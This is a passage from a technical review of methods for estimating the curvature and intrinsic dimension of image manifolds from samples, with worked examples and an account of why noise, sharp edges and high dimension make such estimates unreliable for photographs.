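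Finally, the analyst draws 50,000 pictures of eight sharp-edged squares that slide independently up, down and sideways. The set of pictures has 16 dimensions, two for each square. Suppose TwoNN gives 27 for this set too. An estimate of 27 could then come from either a smooth 34-dimensional surface or a 16-dimensional set of pictures with moving edges.

The analyst could report that the two neighbour methods gave estimates of 22 to 27 dimensions for 50,000 photographs at this resolution, and that test sets with 16 and 34 dimensions gave similar values. The report should also say that local PCA and FLIPD did not meet the limits set in advance, with estimates from 16 to 140. It should not present 34 as an upper limit, because the photographs could vary in many weaker directions that barely affect neighbour distances.

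## Estimating curvature from samples

Dimension estimates depend on how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. Curvature appears only as a small correction to that growth, or as a slight departure from the tangent space, so estimating it takes more data, measured more accurately. Most methods also need the intrinsic dimension d as an input, and for images, estimates of d are unreliable.

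### The number of unknowns

At a distance s from a point, a surface of curvature κ is about κs²/2 away from its tangent space at that point. An error e in that offset changes the curvature estimate by 2e/s², so halving s quadruples this change. The same error changes the estimated slope of the tangent space by only e/s, because slope depends on first derivatives and curvature depends on second derivatives.

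There are also many second derivatives to estimate. The second fundamental form has (D − d) × d(d + 1)/2 entries at each point. For 32 by 32 pixel colour images (D = 3,072) and d = 20, that is 3,052 × 210, or about 641,000.

The most direct method is to fit each of the 3,052 normal coordinates as a quadratic function of the 20 tangent coordinates. Each function has one constant, 20 slopes and 210 second-order coefficients, so the fit needs at least 231 neighbours. With exactly 231, the fitted surface passes through all of them, so any error in the data directly affects the coefficients. If 50,000 points fill a 20-dimensional ball evenly, the 231 nearest to the centre already extend to 0.76 of the ball's radius.

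A wrong value of d also distorts the curvature estimate. Analysing a circle in a plane with d = 2 leaves no normal direction, so the curvature comes out as zero. The scalar curvature S also depends directly on d. A sphere of radius 1 has S = d(d − 1), so using TwoNN's estimate of 27 for a 34-dimensional sphere would change S from 1,122 to 702, even if every bending rate were correct.

### Fitting a quadratic surface

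Sritharan, Wang and Hormoz use quadratic fits in *Computing the Riemannian curvature of image patch and single-cell RNA sequencing data*. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Take all the data points within some radius of the chosen point.
2. Apply PCA to them. The first d directions approximate the tangent space, and the remaining D − d are the normal directions.
3. Fit each normal coordinate as a quadratic function of the tangent coordinates. The second derivatives of these functions are the entries of the second fundamental form.
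4. Combine the entries into the scalar curvature.

A circle of radius 5, whose curvature is 0.2, shows how the fit works. Let p be its lowest point, so that the tangent line is horizontal. The points on the circle at horizontal distances t = 1, 2 and 3 from p have heights z of 0.101, 0.417 and 1.000. We fit the parabola z = at² by least squares:

a = (sum of t²z) / (sum of t⁴)

The curvature estimate is the second derivative, 2a. Using the four points at t = ±1 and ±2 gives 0.208, which is 4% too high. Adding the two points at t = ±3 gives 0.220, which is 10% too high, because a circle rises faster than a parabola.

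A smaller neighbourhood would reduce this bias but make the estimate more sensitive to errors. A single point at t with height z gives a curvature estimate of 2z/t². At t = 1, an error of 0.01 in the height changes the estimate by 0.02, a tenth of the true curvature. At t = 0.5, the same error changes it by 0.08.

To extend the fit to a sphere of radius 5, we can place four points along each of two perpendicular lines through p. These eight points give a curvature of 0.208 in both directions, but they cannot determine the coefficient of the mixed term t₁t₂ because that term is zero along both lines. Adding a ninth point at t₁ = t₂ = 1, where the height is 0.204, gives a mixed coefficient of −0.004, close to the true value of zero.

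The last step uses the Gauss equation, which relates bending in the ambient space to curvature within the manifold. Jones writes it out for any number of normal directions. If α_ij denotes the entries of the matrix for one normal direction, then

S = sum over all normal directions, and over all i and j, of (α_ii α_jj − α_ij²)

For the fitted sphere, this gives 2 × (0.208² − 0.004²), or 0.087, compared with a true value of 0.080. The error roughly doubles, from 4% to 8%, because S is computed from products of bending rates. Errors in the entries can also bias S, which is a serious problem with noisy data.

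### Curvature from one neighbour at a time

A simpler formula needs only one neighbour:

curvature ≈ 2 × (offset in the normal direction) / (distance)²

The curvature estimate, twice the offset divided by the squared distance, is exact for a circle. The point at t = 3 has an offset of 1 and a squared distance of 10, which gives 0.2. However, the normal direction has to be accurate, because tilting the estimated tangent line by one degree changes the value from the neighbour at t = 1 by about 0.035. A quadratic fit with a slope term would absorb the tilt.

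Zhang, Mezrag and colleagues (2025), in *Principal Curvatures Estimation with Applications to Single Cell Data*, apply this formula to surfaces in three-dimensional space. To estimate the principal curvatures, the largest and smallest rates of bending, they average the highest 20% of the one-neighbour values for the largest and the lowest 20% for the smallest. They choose the neighbourhood size separately at each point, based on the share of the variance in the tangent plane. In tests on 5,000 noiseless points, the correlation between their estimates and the true Gaussian curvature (the product of the two principal curvatures) was 0.996 for a torus, 0.988 for an ellipsoid and 0.747 for a saddle.

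The averaging step would fail in high dimensions, where a random neighbour almost never lies along a principal direction. If a 20-dimensional manifold bends in one direction and is flat in the other 19, the average of the highest 20% of the values would be only about 16% of the true maximum. Zhang and colleagues leave higher dimensions to future work.

### The turning of tangent spaces

One can also measure extrinsic curvature directly, by comparing the tangent spaces at two nearby points. Chen, Latifi Jebelli and Rockmore (2025), in *Curvature of High-Dimensional Data*, use the formula

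curvature = 2 sin(θ/2) / (distance between the points)

where θ is the angle between the two tangent spaces. This is exact on a sphere. On the circle of radius 5, two points at a distance of 2 have tangent lines 23 degrees apart, and the formula gives 0.2. Chen and colleagues estimate the tangent spaces by local PCA and average the result over neighbours in all directions.

The method avoids the quadratic fit and its hundreds of coefficients, but it gives only a single number without a sign. On a saddle that bends upwards at a rate of 1 along one axis and downwards at a rate of 1 along the other, the tangent plane turns at a rate of 1 whichever way one moves. The method therefore gives the same value for this saddle as for a sphere of radius 1, although S is −2 for the saddle and 2 for the sphere. Because an angle cannot be negative, errors in the tangent spaces tend to make the manifold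 look more curved than it is, so Chen and colleagues add a correction based on a model of those errors.

Their formulas apply to hypersurfaces, which have a single normal direction. They expect the approach to extend to manifolds with more normal directions, where the angle between two tangent spaces can be defined in several ways.

### The growth of ball volumes

Hickok and Blumberg estimate scalar curvature without using coordinates at all. They start from the relation between S and the volume of a small ball in the manifold, and need only the distances between data points. To apply it to a cloud of points, they proceed as follows:

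1. Estimate distances along the manifold in the same way as Isomap.
2. Estimate the dimension d with the MLE estimator, and the density of the data at each point with a smoothed count of its neighbours.
3. For each radius r, estimate the volume of the ball around x by adding up 1/density over the data points inside it and dividing by n − 1, where n is the number of points.
4. Divide by the volume of a flat ball and fit the curve 1 + Cr² to the results. The estimate is S = −6(d + 2)C.

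They prove that the estimate approaches the true scalar curvature as the sample grows, if d is correct and the radii shrink at a suitable rate. Small errors in the distances cause only small errors in the estimate.

Curvature is hard to estimate from samples because it barely changes the area of a small disc. On a sphere of radius 1, a disc of radius 0.3 has an area only 0.75% below that of a flat disc. If the disc contains 18,000 sample points, random variation in that count is also about 0.75%, and getting that many points in the disc would take about 800,000 on the whole sphere. Hickok and Blumberg therefore use much larger balls. On spheres of radius 1, their largest ball has a radius of π/2 and covers half the sphere.

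The ball method works on a sphere because the curvature is the same everywhere. On a torus, they recovered the sign of the curvature in each region but not its value near the inner rim, where it is lowest, which they attribute to large balls smoothing out local variation. Zhang and colleagues compared the ball method with their own on the same three surfaces without noise. The ball method's root-mean-square error in Gaussian curvature was 1.30 on the torus and 2.03 on the saddle, compared with 0.46 and 0.29 for their method. On the ellipsoid, the ball method was slightly better, with an error of 0.39 compared with 0.43.

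Uneven sampling can be mistaken for curvature. Suppose that points on a flat sheet are densest at x, and that the density falls in proportion to the squared distance from x, by 1% at a distance of 0.1. Small discs around x contain slightly fewer points than they would if the density were the same everywhere as at x. Without a correction for density, the method would return S = 12, the value for a sphere of radius 0.41. The density estimate therefore has to be accurate to well under 1% at this scale. For photographs, whose density probably varies by large factors, that accuracy seems unachievable.

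In higher dimensions, the formula itself stops being useful. For a 20-dimensional sphere of radius 1, it gives a volume ratio of 1 − 2.88r², which becomes negative when r exceeds 0.59. With 50,000 points on that sphere, the nearest neighbour is typically about 0.71 away, so a ball large enough to contain even one neighbour is usually too large for the approximation. Hickok and Blumberg found that accuracy fell as the dimension of their test spheres rose, which they attribute mainly to exponential growth of the error in the volume ratios.

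### Random walks

Bhaskar, MacDonald and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Curvature for Estimating Local Curvature in High Dimensional Data*, measure how slowly a random walk leaves its starting point. At each step, the walk jumps from one data point to another, with nearby points more likely. On a sphere, paths from a point spread out less than on a plane, so the walk is more likely to remain close by. On a saddle they spread out more. The diffusion curvature at x is

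C(x) = (probability that the walk is within the ball around x after t steps) / (number of data points in the ball)

The definition does not require tangent spaces or an estimate of d. Its values are never negative, so they cannot show whether a region curves like a sphere or like a saddle. Bhaskar and colleagues accept that the values are only relative. The values also depend on the sample size, because doubling the number of data points roughly halves the probability of being at any one point.

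Diffusion curvature is also harder to interpret if the dimension varies from place to place, as it probably does for images. A random walk escapes faster when it has more directions to move in, so a low value could mean a higher dimension instead of a lower curvature. Even on Zhang and colleagues' three noiseless surfaces, which are all two-dimensional, the correlation between diffusion curvature and Gaussian curvature was only 0.45, 0.15 and 0.40.

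### The Laplacian

Random walks also lead to the Laplacian, an operator that compares a function's value at each point with its average nearby. On a line, it is the second derivative, up to sign. The Laplacian determines all distances within a manifold, and therefore the manifold's scalar curvature. To estimate the Laplacian from data, one gives each pair of points a weight that decreases with distance, typically exp(−distance²/ε), where ε sets the scale.

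One approach uses the Laplacian's eigenvalues λ. For a surface without an edge, the sum of exp(−λt) over all the eigenvalues behaves at small t like

(1 / 4πt) × (area + (t/6) × total scalar curvature)

Fitting this formula gives the average scalar curvature. Sritharan and colleagues tried it on 10,000 points from a sphere of radius 1, where S = 2 everywhere, and always got a value above 3. They found that reducing the estimate to about 2.5 would take about 10 million points. They concluded that the method was very unlikely to measure how curvature varies from point to point, and used quadratic fits instead.

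Other approaches apply the Laplacian to functions. If Δ is the Laplacian with the sign that makes its eigenvalues positive, the expression

Γ(f, h) = (f Δh + h Δf − Δ(fh)) / 2

equals the dot product of the gradients of f and h. On a line, for example, taking f and h both equal to the coordinate x gives 1. Applying the same construction twice brings in second derivatives. Ache and Warren (2014), in *Ricci Curvature and the Manifold Learning Problem*, use this to estimate the Ricci curvature, a d-by-d matrix whose diagonal entries add up to S. They prove that the estimate converges for points sampled evenly from a smooth closed manifold. Computing a single value takes on the order of n³ operations, which is about 10¹⁴ for 50,000 images, although they expect that ignoring distant pairs would save most of the work.

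Jones uses Γ to find the second fundamental form. The dot products of the gradients of all D pixel coordinates form a D-by-D matrix. Ideally it has d eigenvalues of 1, whose eigenvectors span the tangent space, and D − d eigenvalues of 0, whose eigenvectors are the normal directions. The second derivative of a normal coordinate f along the gradients of two tangent coordinates h₁ and h₂ is then

(Γ(h₁, Γ(h₂, f)) + Γ(h₂, Γ(h₁, f)) − Γ(f, Γ(h₁, h₂))) / 2

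and the Gauss equation turns these derivatives into S.

This method estimates the same numbers as a quadratic fit, but its weights fall off smoothly instead of cutting off at the edge of a neighbourhood, and the program sets their scale automatically. In Jones's tests on a torus, it was about as accurate as quadratic fitting on dense, clean data, and more accurate on sparse or noisy data. Hickok and Blumberg's method was much less accurate than either. The theorem Jones relies on covers a single application of the estimated Laplacian, but the curvature formula applies it twice, so convergence has not yet been proved.

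Jones restricts the tests to three dimensions. If 50 points are enough to identify a noisy circle, a surface needs about 50² points and a three-dimensional shape about 50³, or 125,000. By the same rule, a ten-dimensional shape would need about 10¹⁷ points. Jones argues that with any realistic amount of noise, nobody could learn the detailed geometry of a 20-dimensional manifold from data.

### Differentiating a trained network

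A trained decoder seems to avoid the shortage of neighbours. It turns d numbers z₁, …, z_d into an image x, and a computer can differentiate it exactly at any point. The calculation has three steps:

1. Compute the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives. Its columns e_i = ∂x/∂z_i are tangent vectors, and their dot products g_ij = e_i · e_j form the metric, which gives distances and angles on the manifold.
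2. Compute the second derivatives of x with respect to each pair z_i and z_j. Remove the part that lies in the tangent space, and call the remaining vector N_ij.
3. Divide by the metric to correct for how far the image moves when z changes.

A decoder that maps an angle z to a point on a circle of radius R provides a simple check. Its first derivative has length R, so the metric is R². The second derivative also has length R and points along the normal, so the curvature is R/R², or 1/R.

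In higher dimensions, the sectional curvature describes the two-dimensional slice in which only z_i and z_j vary:

K_ij = (N_ii · N_jj − |N_ij|²) / (g_ii g_jj − g_ij²)

It is positive where the slice curves like a sphere and negative where it curves like a saddle.

Bouss, Nestler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Neural Manifolds' Properties and Curvatures using Normalizing Flows*, applied this calculation to recordings from 774 channels in the visual cortex of macaque monkeys resting with their eyes open or closed. They trained a normalising flow with an extra penalty that pushes the most important variation into the first few of its inputs. The flow described the activity as four overlapping clusters. For each cluster, they kept ten inputs, approximated the flow by a quadratic function and computed the curvature at the most likely point. The scalar curvatures were −0.097, −0.052,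 −0.012 and −0.011, which they interpret as two saddle-shaped clusters and two nearly flat ones.

The scale of these numbers is unclear because Bouss and colleagues describe scalar curvature as an average of sectional curvatures but print a formula that sums over 90 ordered pairs of directions. They also report that the most curved cluster departs furthest from a Gaussian distribution, and take this as a sign that geometry and statistics are linked. But they calculate both properties from the same quadratic approximation, so some of the agreement comes from the method. If the approximation's second-order coefficients were zero, the cluster would be exactly flat and exactly Gaussian.

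No one can check the values against a known curvature either. Training rewards a network for assigning high probability to the data or reproducing them, and neither goal determines the network's second derivatives. Adding a ripple of height 0.001 that repeats every 0.06 units would hardly move a curve, but it would change the curvature by up to about 10. Whether a network contains such ripples depends on its design and training as well as on the data.

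Many decoders use ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. The formula cannot give a meaningful curvature for such a decoder, because the decoder is made of flat pieces and its second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. If the decoder approximates a circle with a thousand-sided polygon, the formula returns a curvature of zero, but it would return a positive value for a decoder with smooth units that produces almost the same picture. Bouss and colleagues' quadratic approximation also restricts the second derivatives, by assuming that they are the same throughout a cluster.

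### Projecting rays to the closest point

In *Extrinsic Curvature Estimation by Closest Point Projection of Rays*, Liu and Tsai (2026) assume only that a program can find the closest point on the manifold to any nearby point. They do not need a fitted surface or a decoder.

Consider the circle of radius 5 again, and a starting point 1 unit outside it. If the starting point moves sideways by a small distance h, it moves along a circle of radius 6, so its closest point moves by only 5h/6. If it starts 1 unit inside, its closest point moves by 5h/4. The closest point therefore lags behind or runs ahead by an amount that depends on the curvature. In general, if the starting point is at a distance ζ from the manifold and moves by h along a principal direction with curvature κ, the closest point moves by

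μ = h / (1 − ζκ)

Solving for the curvature gives κ = (1 − h/μ) / ζ. For the starting point outside the circle, κ = 1 − 6/5 = −0.2. The curvature is negative because the circle bends away from the starting point.

The analyst does not need to know the principal directions in advance. For a hypersurface, the method works as follows:

1. Choose a starting point closer to the manifold than its reach, and find its closest point y.
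2. Choose D random directions at right angles to one another. Take a step of length h along each, find the new closest point, and record how far it is from y and in which direction.
3. Combine these displacements into a D-by-D matrix and find its eigenvalues μ. One of them is close to zero and belongs to the normal direction.
4. Convert each of the others into a principal curvature with the formula above. The eigenvectors give the principal directions.

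Stepping both forwards and backwards along each direction doubles the number of projections, but reduces the error from order h to order h².

Liu and Tsai tested the method on hypersurfaces defined by a formula, which let them compute closest points almost exactly. In spaces of 8 to 128 dimensions, with steps of 0.0001, the largest error in any principal curvature was about 0.0002, which is very small compared with the true curvatures, mostly between about 0.5 and 2.

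An image manifold would have thousands of normal directions, and each starting point reveals the bending towards only one of them. Liu and Tsai therefore move the starting point to each normal direction, which would take about 67,000 projections per image for d = 20 and D = 3,072. They tested this version on two-dimensional surfaces in spaces of up to 100 dimensions, again with exact projections, and the error hardly changed as they added normal directions. However, the surfaces did not bend towards the added directions, so the test does not show what happens when a manifold bends towards thousands of directions at once.

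### When the projection is a lookup

Nobody has a formula for the manifold underlying a collection of photographs. The natural substitute is to look up the nearest photograph in the collection. But as the starting point moves, the nearest photograph stays the same for a while and then jumps to another. A very small step usually leaves it unchanged, so the curvature formula gives no useful estimate.

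The step h must therefore be several times the spacing between data points, which Liu and Tsai call ε. They prove that the lookup adds an error of order ε/h, while the error from using a finite step grows with h. If h is always the same multiple of ε, then ε/h stays constant and more data barely helps. This happened in their tests on points from a sphere and an ellipsoid in three-dimensional space, where a quadratic fit to the 64 nearest points was more accurate. Liu and Tsai do not recommend their method for dense, low-dimensional data.

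They argue that its advantage is that it takes less computation. For a hypersurface, the computation excluding the projections grows as D³, compared with D⁶ for a quadratic fit. But this comparison doesn't apply to images, where d is far smaller than D. With d = 20 and D = 3,072, the quadratic fit solves for only 231 coefficients per normal direction, which takes less computation than finding the eigenvalues of a 3,072-by-3,072 matrix.

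Sample size is a bigger obstacle. On the 20-dimensional sphere with 50,000 points, the typical spacing of about 0.7 is close to the reach of 1. A step of several spacings would far exceed the reach, so no suitable step exists. Liu and Tsai report that in their first tests on point clouds, errors grew with the number of normal directions, and they leave that case to future work.

Denoising with a diffusion model might give a better projection than a lookup. The curvature would then describe the surface the network has learned, as it does with a decoder.

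### The dimensions tested so far

The table lists the shapes of known curvature on which researchers have tested each method.

| Method | Main inputs besides the data | Test shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic fit | d, neighbourhood size | Spheres of several dimensions, a Klein bottle |
| One-neighbour formula | Thresholds for choosing neighbourhoods | Surfaces in ordinary space |
| Turning of tangent spaces | d, model of the errors | Spheres of 3, 5, 10 and 12 dimensions |
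| Ball volumes | d, density, largest radius | Spheres of 2, 3, 5 and 7 dimensions, and other surfaces |
| Diffusion curvature | Number of steps, ball size | Surfaces |
| Jones's Laplacian method | d | Shapes of up to 3 dimensions |
| Rays with exact projection | A formula for the manifold | Hypersurfaces of up to 127 dimensions |
| Rays with a lookup | Step length | A sphere and an ellipsoid in ordinary space |

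The only tests above 12 dimensions used a formula for the manifold instead of a sample. Published dimension estimates for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are mostly higher than 12, and they may be too low.

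## Why curvature estimates fail on images

Curvature estimators work best on clean samples from smooth, low-dimensional surfaces. Images contain noise, which can make flat data look curved, and sharp edges, which can make the true curvature infinite. They also probably vary in more than ten independent ways, and in high dimensions the error shrinks very slowly as the sample grows.

### Noise looks like bending

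Suppose the data lie on a flat sheet with a single normal direction, so the true curvature is zero. An analyst uses noisy neighbours to estimate the normals at two points 0.2 apart, and each estimate is off by 0.1 radian, or about 6 degrees. The errors cancel if they point the same way, but if they are at right angles, the estimated normals differ by √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14 radian. The apparent curvature is 0.14/0.2, or 0.7, which is the curvature of a sphere of radius 1.4.

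On a sheet of m dimensions, the normal can tilt in m independent directions, so when m is large, two random errors in the normal are nearly always close to perpendicular. The apparent curvature falls below 0.25 only if the errors point within 29 degrees of each other. The chance of this is about one in six when m = 2 and about one in 20,000 when m = 12.

Averaging over more neighbours doesn't remove the bias, because nearly all of them give a value near 0.7. Using closer neighbours makes the bias worse, since the same errors at a distance of 0.1 give 1.4. The errors also grow with dimension, as an error of 0.03 radian in each direction adds up to 0.05 when m = 3 and 0.10 when m = 12.

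Real bending combines with these errors in the same way. At a distance of 0.2, a surface of curvature 1 appears to have a curvature of about 1.22, and one of curvature 0.1 appears to have 0.71, which is almost indistinguishable from the result for the flat sheet.

Chen and colleagues found this bias on spheres even without added noise, because a finite sample also gives imperfect tangent spaces. They correct it in four steps:

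1. Simulate many point clouds with the same density and noise as the data, and record how the estimated normals scatter around the true one.
2. Describe the scatter with a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which is the equivalent of a bell curve for directions, or with a mixture of up to four of them.
3. Calculate which measured angles each possible true angle would produce.
4. Choose the true angle that makes the measured angles most probable, and convert it to a curvature.

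For small errors, this is roughly the same as subtracting the expected squared error from the squared angle. In the flat-sheet example, the squared angle is 0.02 and each of the two normals contributes an expected squared error of 0.01, so the result is zero.

In tests on spheres of 3, 5, 10 and 12 dimensions, with noise of up to 0.05 per coordinate, the corrected estimates were close to the true curvature, with a small bias where the fitted distribution did not match the scatter well. But the tests needed very large samples. For spheres of radius 2, Chen and colleagues used 3,160 points in three dimensions and about 145 million in twelve. The larger sample put about 200 points in the neighbourhood used to estimate a tangent space. Keeping 200 points in a neighbourhood of the same size on a 20-dimensional sphere would take a sample of more than 300 billion points.

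Chen and colleagues also calibrated the correction on simulated spheres with the same dimension, radius, density and noise as the test data, an advantage it would not have on photographs. For real data, they propose estimating the density and noise first and then simulating points around a flat space, but leave this to future work.

Scalar curvature has the opposite bias. The Gauss equation subtracts the squares of the mixed entries of the second fundamental form, and an error in an entry makes its square too large on average. If the errors in different entries are independent and have variance v, the estimate of S is too low by

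v × d(d − 1) × (D − d)

For d = 20 and D = 3,072, errors of 0.01 per entry lower S by about 116, compared with a true value of 380 on a sphere of radius 1.

Sritharan, Wang and Hormoz acknowledge such a bias in *Computing the Riemannian curvature of image patch and single-cell RNA sequencing data*. For 10,000 noiseless points on an ordinary sphere, where S = 2, their estimates were 0.17 too low on average, and their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value at only 73% of the points. Chen and colleagues point out that the bias in these tests grew with the noise and the ambient dimension.

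### Sharp edges have no finite curvature

Even a noiseless set of images can lack a curvature to estimate. An example is the set of one-dimensional signals that are 0 to the left of an edge and 1 to the right, with the edge at different positions. Moving the edge by s moves the signal a distance of √s, the same square-root growth as for the sliding white square. Dividing this distance by s gives 1/√s, which grows without limit as s shrinks. The signal therefore has no finite rate of change from which to compute a curvature.

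The curve of signals traced by a moving edge has no tangent either. If the edge moves by s and then by s again, the two movements change separate stretches of the signal, so the two displacements are at right angles. This is true for every step size, so the curve's direction does not converge as the steps shrink.

In *The Multiscale Structure of Non-Differentiable Image Manifolds* (2005), Wakin, Donoho and colleagues build on calculations by Donoho and Grimes to show that the same problem affects pictures in which sharp edges move. Describing the movement with different parameters doesn't help. Wakin and colleagues used local PCA to fit tangent planes to pictures of a sliding disc, first in one neighbourhood and then in a neighbourhood half as wide, and the two planes were about 30 degrees apart. The tangent plane fitted to such pictures therefore depends on the scale the analyst chooses.

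Blurring the edge gives the curve a tangent and a finite curvature. If the blur is Gaussian with width σ, the rate of change of the signal as the edge moves is a Gaussian bump with squared length 1/(2σ√π). The second derivative has squared length 1/(4σ³√π) and is at right angles to the first. The curvature is the length of the second derivative divided by the squared length of the first:

curvature = π^(1/4) / √σ

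This curvature is 1.33 at σ = 1, 0.67 at σ = 4 and 13.3 at σ = 0.01. The curvature of a set of photographs therefore depends partly on how sharply the camera was focused. It also depends on contrast, because doubling the height of the step doubles every distance and halves the curvature. *A geometric approach to multi-view compressive imaging* illustrates the effect of blur with pictures of a teapot taken from different camera positions. Their manifold becomes smoother as the pictures are blurred more.

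The tangent also turns quickly, by about 0.71/σ radian for each pixel the edge moves, where σ is the blur in pixels. This rate doesn't depend on contrast. At σ = 1, the tangents for edges four pixels apart differ by 89 degrees. Estimators that compare more distant images miss most of this turning. The true curvature at σ = 1 is 1.33, but applying Chen and colleagues' formula to exact tangents gives 1.28 for edges one pixel apart, 0.83 for four pixels and 0.37 for sixteen. Even without noise, the sample's spacing can change the estimate by more than a factor of three.

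An analyst can still use the geometry of images blurred by a stated amount. Wakin and colleagues located a disc in a noiseless 256-by-256-pixel picture by starting with a heavy blur and reducing it in steps, following the tangent plane at each step. The final error was less than a ten-thousandth of a pixel. But no single blur gives the curvature of the unblurred set. Halving a small blur turns the disc's tangent plane by about 26.6 degrees, and halving it again turns the plane by the same amount.

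Blurring does not remove the sudden changes that occur when objects hide one another. When a square slides towards the right border of a picture, its left and right edges both move. Once the right edge has left the frame, only the left edge moves within the picture, so the tangent to the curve of images turns by 45 degrees. The curve has a corner there, and its curvature is infinite however much the images are blurred.

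Similar corners occur where part of a solid object comes into or goes out of view. Tilting a cube forwards from a head-on view reveals a different face from tilting it backwards. A cube can rotate in only three independent ways, but Wakin and colleagues found that pictures near this view varied mainly in five directions, even after blurring. A curvature estimate there would mix several tangent spaces. Exact head-on views of a single cube are rare, but a photograph of leaves or a crowd contains many objects close to appearing or disappearing.

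### The Klein bottle of image patches

Natural photographs provide one curved surface with a known formula when examined nine pixels at a time. Lee and colleagues studied high-contrast patches of 3 by 3 pixels from natural scenes. These patches usually contain part of an object's edge, so they show gradients or stripes far more often than random speckle. Carlsson and colleagues later found that the most common patches, once adjusted for brightness and contrast, form a set with the same holes as a Klein bottle.

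A Klein bottle is a closed two-dimensional surface made by joining the ends of a tube, as in a ring, but with one end flipped. Here, one coordinate is the angle of the stripes. The other runs from an edge (light on one side, dark on the other) to a bar (light in the middle, dark on both sides), and then to their negatives. The flip occurs because half a turn leaves a bar unchanged but swaps the light and dark sides of an edge.

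Carlsson and colleagues wrote a formula that turns the two coordinates into a patch, which lets us calculate the surface's scalar curvature exactly. Sritharan and colleagues measured the curvature on about 420,000 real patches, and it did not match the calculated curvature.

To find the cause, they replaced each patch with the nearest point on the model surface. Their estimator then gave roughly the right curvature, so the estimator alone did not cause the mismatch. Adding Gaussian noise to the model points reproduced the mismatch, but using larger neighbourhoods on the model did not. At the best-matching noise level, the points were typically 0.132 from the model surface, close to the 0.148 for the real patches.

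Sritharan and colleagues added higher-order terms to the formula to see whether a more flexible surface could explain the patches without noise. This reduced the typical distance to 0.115, but the new surface's curvature matched the data even less well. It varied rapidly from place to place, and they found no such variation in the patches even when they used all 130 million. They concluded that the original Klein bottle with added noise is the better model.

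Their explanation is plausible, and the similar distances support it, although they chose the noise level to fit the curvature. It also implies that the measured curvature was not the Klein bottle's. A two-dimensional surface in nine-dimensional space, with hundreds of thousands of samples, should be an easy case, yet variation around the surface changed the estimate. For whole photographs, no comparable formula exists that could reveal such an error.

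Robinett and colleagues used the patch model to test whether their collection of small quadratic maps preserves the surface's holes and the lengths of paths along it, and reported that it does so better than competing methods. The test reconstructs a known surface, so it gives no information about the curvature of larger images.

### Image sets on a dense grid

Derivatives are difficult to estimate from scattered points, so Koulakis and Seibold generate images on a regular grid of known controls. Their version of dSprites contains a square, an ellipse and a heart, with 16 values each for size, angle, horizontal position and vertical position, which gives 65,536 images per shape. They also extend COIL-20, a set of photographs of 20 objects on a turntable, by rotating and rescaling each photograph.

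With a grid, one can estimate a derivative by subtracting the previous picture from the next and dividing by the change in the control between them. Repeating this for every control gives the metric and then the scalar curvature. If the surface is smooth enough, halving the grid spacing divides the error by about four.

Koulakis and Seibold compared the grid method with Sritharan and colleagues' quadratic fit on spheres of two, three and four dimensions, a torus and a hyperboloid, using up to 20,000 points. They tried 50 neighbourhood sizes for the quadratic fit and used the known curvature to pick the best. The grid method was still much more accurate, but it used the exact coordinates of every point, which the quadratic fit did not have. The comparison therefore shows how much accuracy an analyst loses when the controls are unknown, as they are for photographs.

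The grid method works only up to four or five dimensions because the number of pictures grows exponentially with the number of controls. With 16 values per control, the grid has about a million pictures for five controls and about a trillion for ten. At 64 by 64 pixels and four bytes per value, the pictures for one shape with five controls take 17 gigabytes.

A finer grid can also make the estimates worse. At a fixed resolution, pictures that are very close together on the grid differ mainly in how rasterisation, the conversion of shapes into pixels, assigns greys along an edge. Rasterisation's small irregularities hardly affect a picture, but they can distort curvature estimates, which depend on repeated differences. Koulakis and Seibold's calculation uses third derivatives, so halving the grid spacing can multiply the effect of a fixed irregularity by eight.

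Researchers demonstrated the problem with pictures of an ellipse that slides sideways and rotates. Although the motion was simple, rapid oscillations appeared in the estimated curvature as the grid became finer. Smoothing the metric before computing the curvature removed much of the oscillation, but smoothing can also remove real variation. They recommend raising the image resolution along with the number of grid points.

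A coarse grid also makes curvature estimates unreliable. Positions in the dSprites set change by whole pixels. Even with the optional 0.8-pixel blur, the tangents for a straight edge in neighbouring pictures would be about 47 degrees apart, too far for an accurate derivative. The COIL-20 grid uses turntable views 20 degrees apart, so a mark on the object 20 pixels from the axis can move about seven pixels between views.

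No one knows the exact curvature of these image sets, so Koulakis and Seibold checked whether the estimates changed as they refined the grid. Volume was the most stable quantity, while curvature varied more and reach had isolated jumps for some shapes. Koulakis and Seibold describe 16 values per control as a practical compromise and say that the estimates have not fully converged. The grids are useful for comparing estimators under controlled conditions, but their curvature values are not precise enough to serve as a standard.

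### How fast the errors can shrink

More data reduces the error in curvature estimates, but the rate depends strongly on the manifold's dimension, d. Aamari and Levrard proved in 2019 that with n points, the error can shrink like n^(−2/d) on a manifold with four derivatives and like n^(−3/d) on one with five, apart from logarithmic factors (summarised in Koulakis and Seibold).

The rates for reach are slower. They come from an estimator that takes every pair of points p and q and computes

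(distance from p to q)² / (2 × distance from q to the tangent space at p)

The reach estimate is the smallest value over all pairs of points. On a circle of radius 5, every pair gives 5. A sample usually misses the pair with the smallest value, so with clean data and exact tangent spaces, the estimate can only err by being too large. Overestimating the reach is dangerous because most guarantees require the reach to exceed some minimum. Noise lowers the estimate. On a flat sheet, whose reach is infinite, a single pair 0.2 apart with a false offset of 0.05 reduces it to 0.4.

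The following table shows how many times larger the sample must be to halve the error, ignoring logarithmic factors. The rates for reach are for the case where the tangent spaces are already known.

| Quantity | Error shrinks like | d = 4 | d = 10 | d = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature, five derivatives | n^(−3/d) | 2.5 | 10 | 102 |
| Curvature, four derivatives | n^(−2/d) | 4 | 32 | 1,024 |
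| Reach set by a bottleneck | n^(−1/d) | 16 | 1,024 | 1 million |
| Reach set by bending | n^(−2/(3d − 1)) | 45 | 23,000 | 760 million |

At d = 20 and the fastest of these rates, an analyst with 50,000 images would need about 5 million to halve the error in curvature and about 230 billion to reduce it to a tenth. The figures for reach describe one estimator, so a better estimator might need less data.

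The faster rate for curvature is also hard to achieve in practice because it relies on fitting higher-degree polynomials. A fourth-degree polynomial in 20 variables has 10,626 coefficients, so each fit would need at least a fifth of the images in a 50,000-image dataset, which is too many for the fit to be very local.

These guarantees do not apply to images with sharp edges, because the rates require a manifold that is several times differentiable, and a moving sharp edge makes it non-differentiable. Blurring restores the derivatives, but the rates become useful only when the edges in neighbouring pictures are less than one blur width apart. If each of 20 controls can move an edge across ten blur widths, a grid with one picture per blur width in every direction would contain 10²⁰ pictures.

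## What the estimates can support about neural networks

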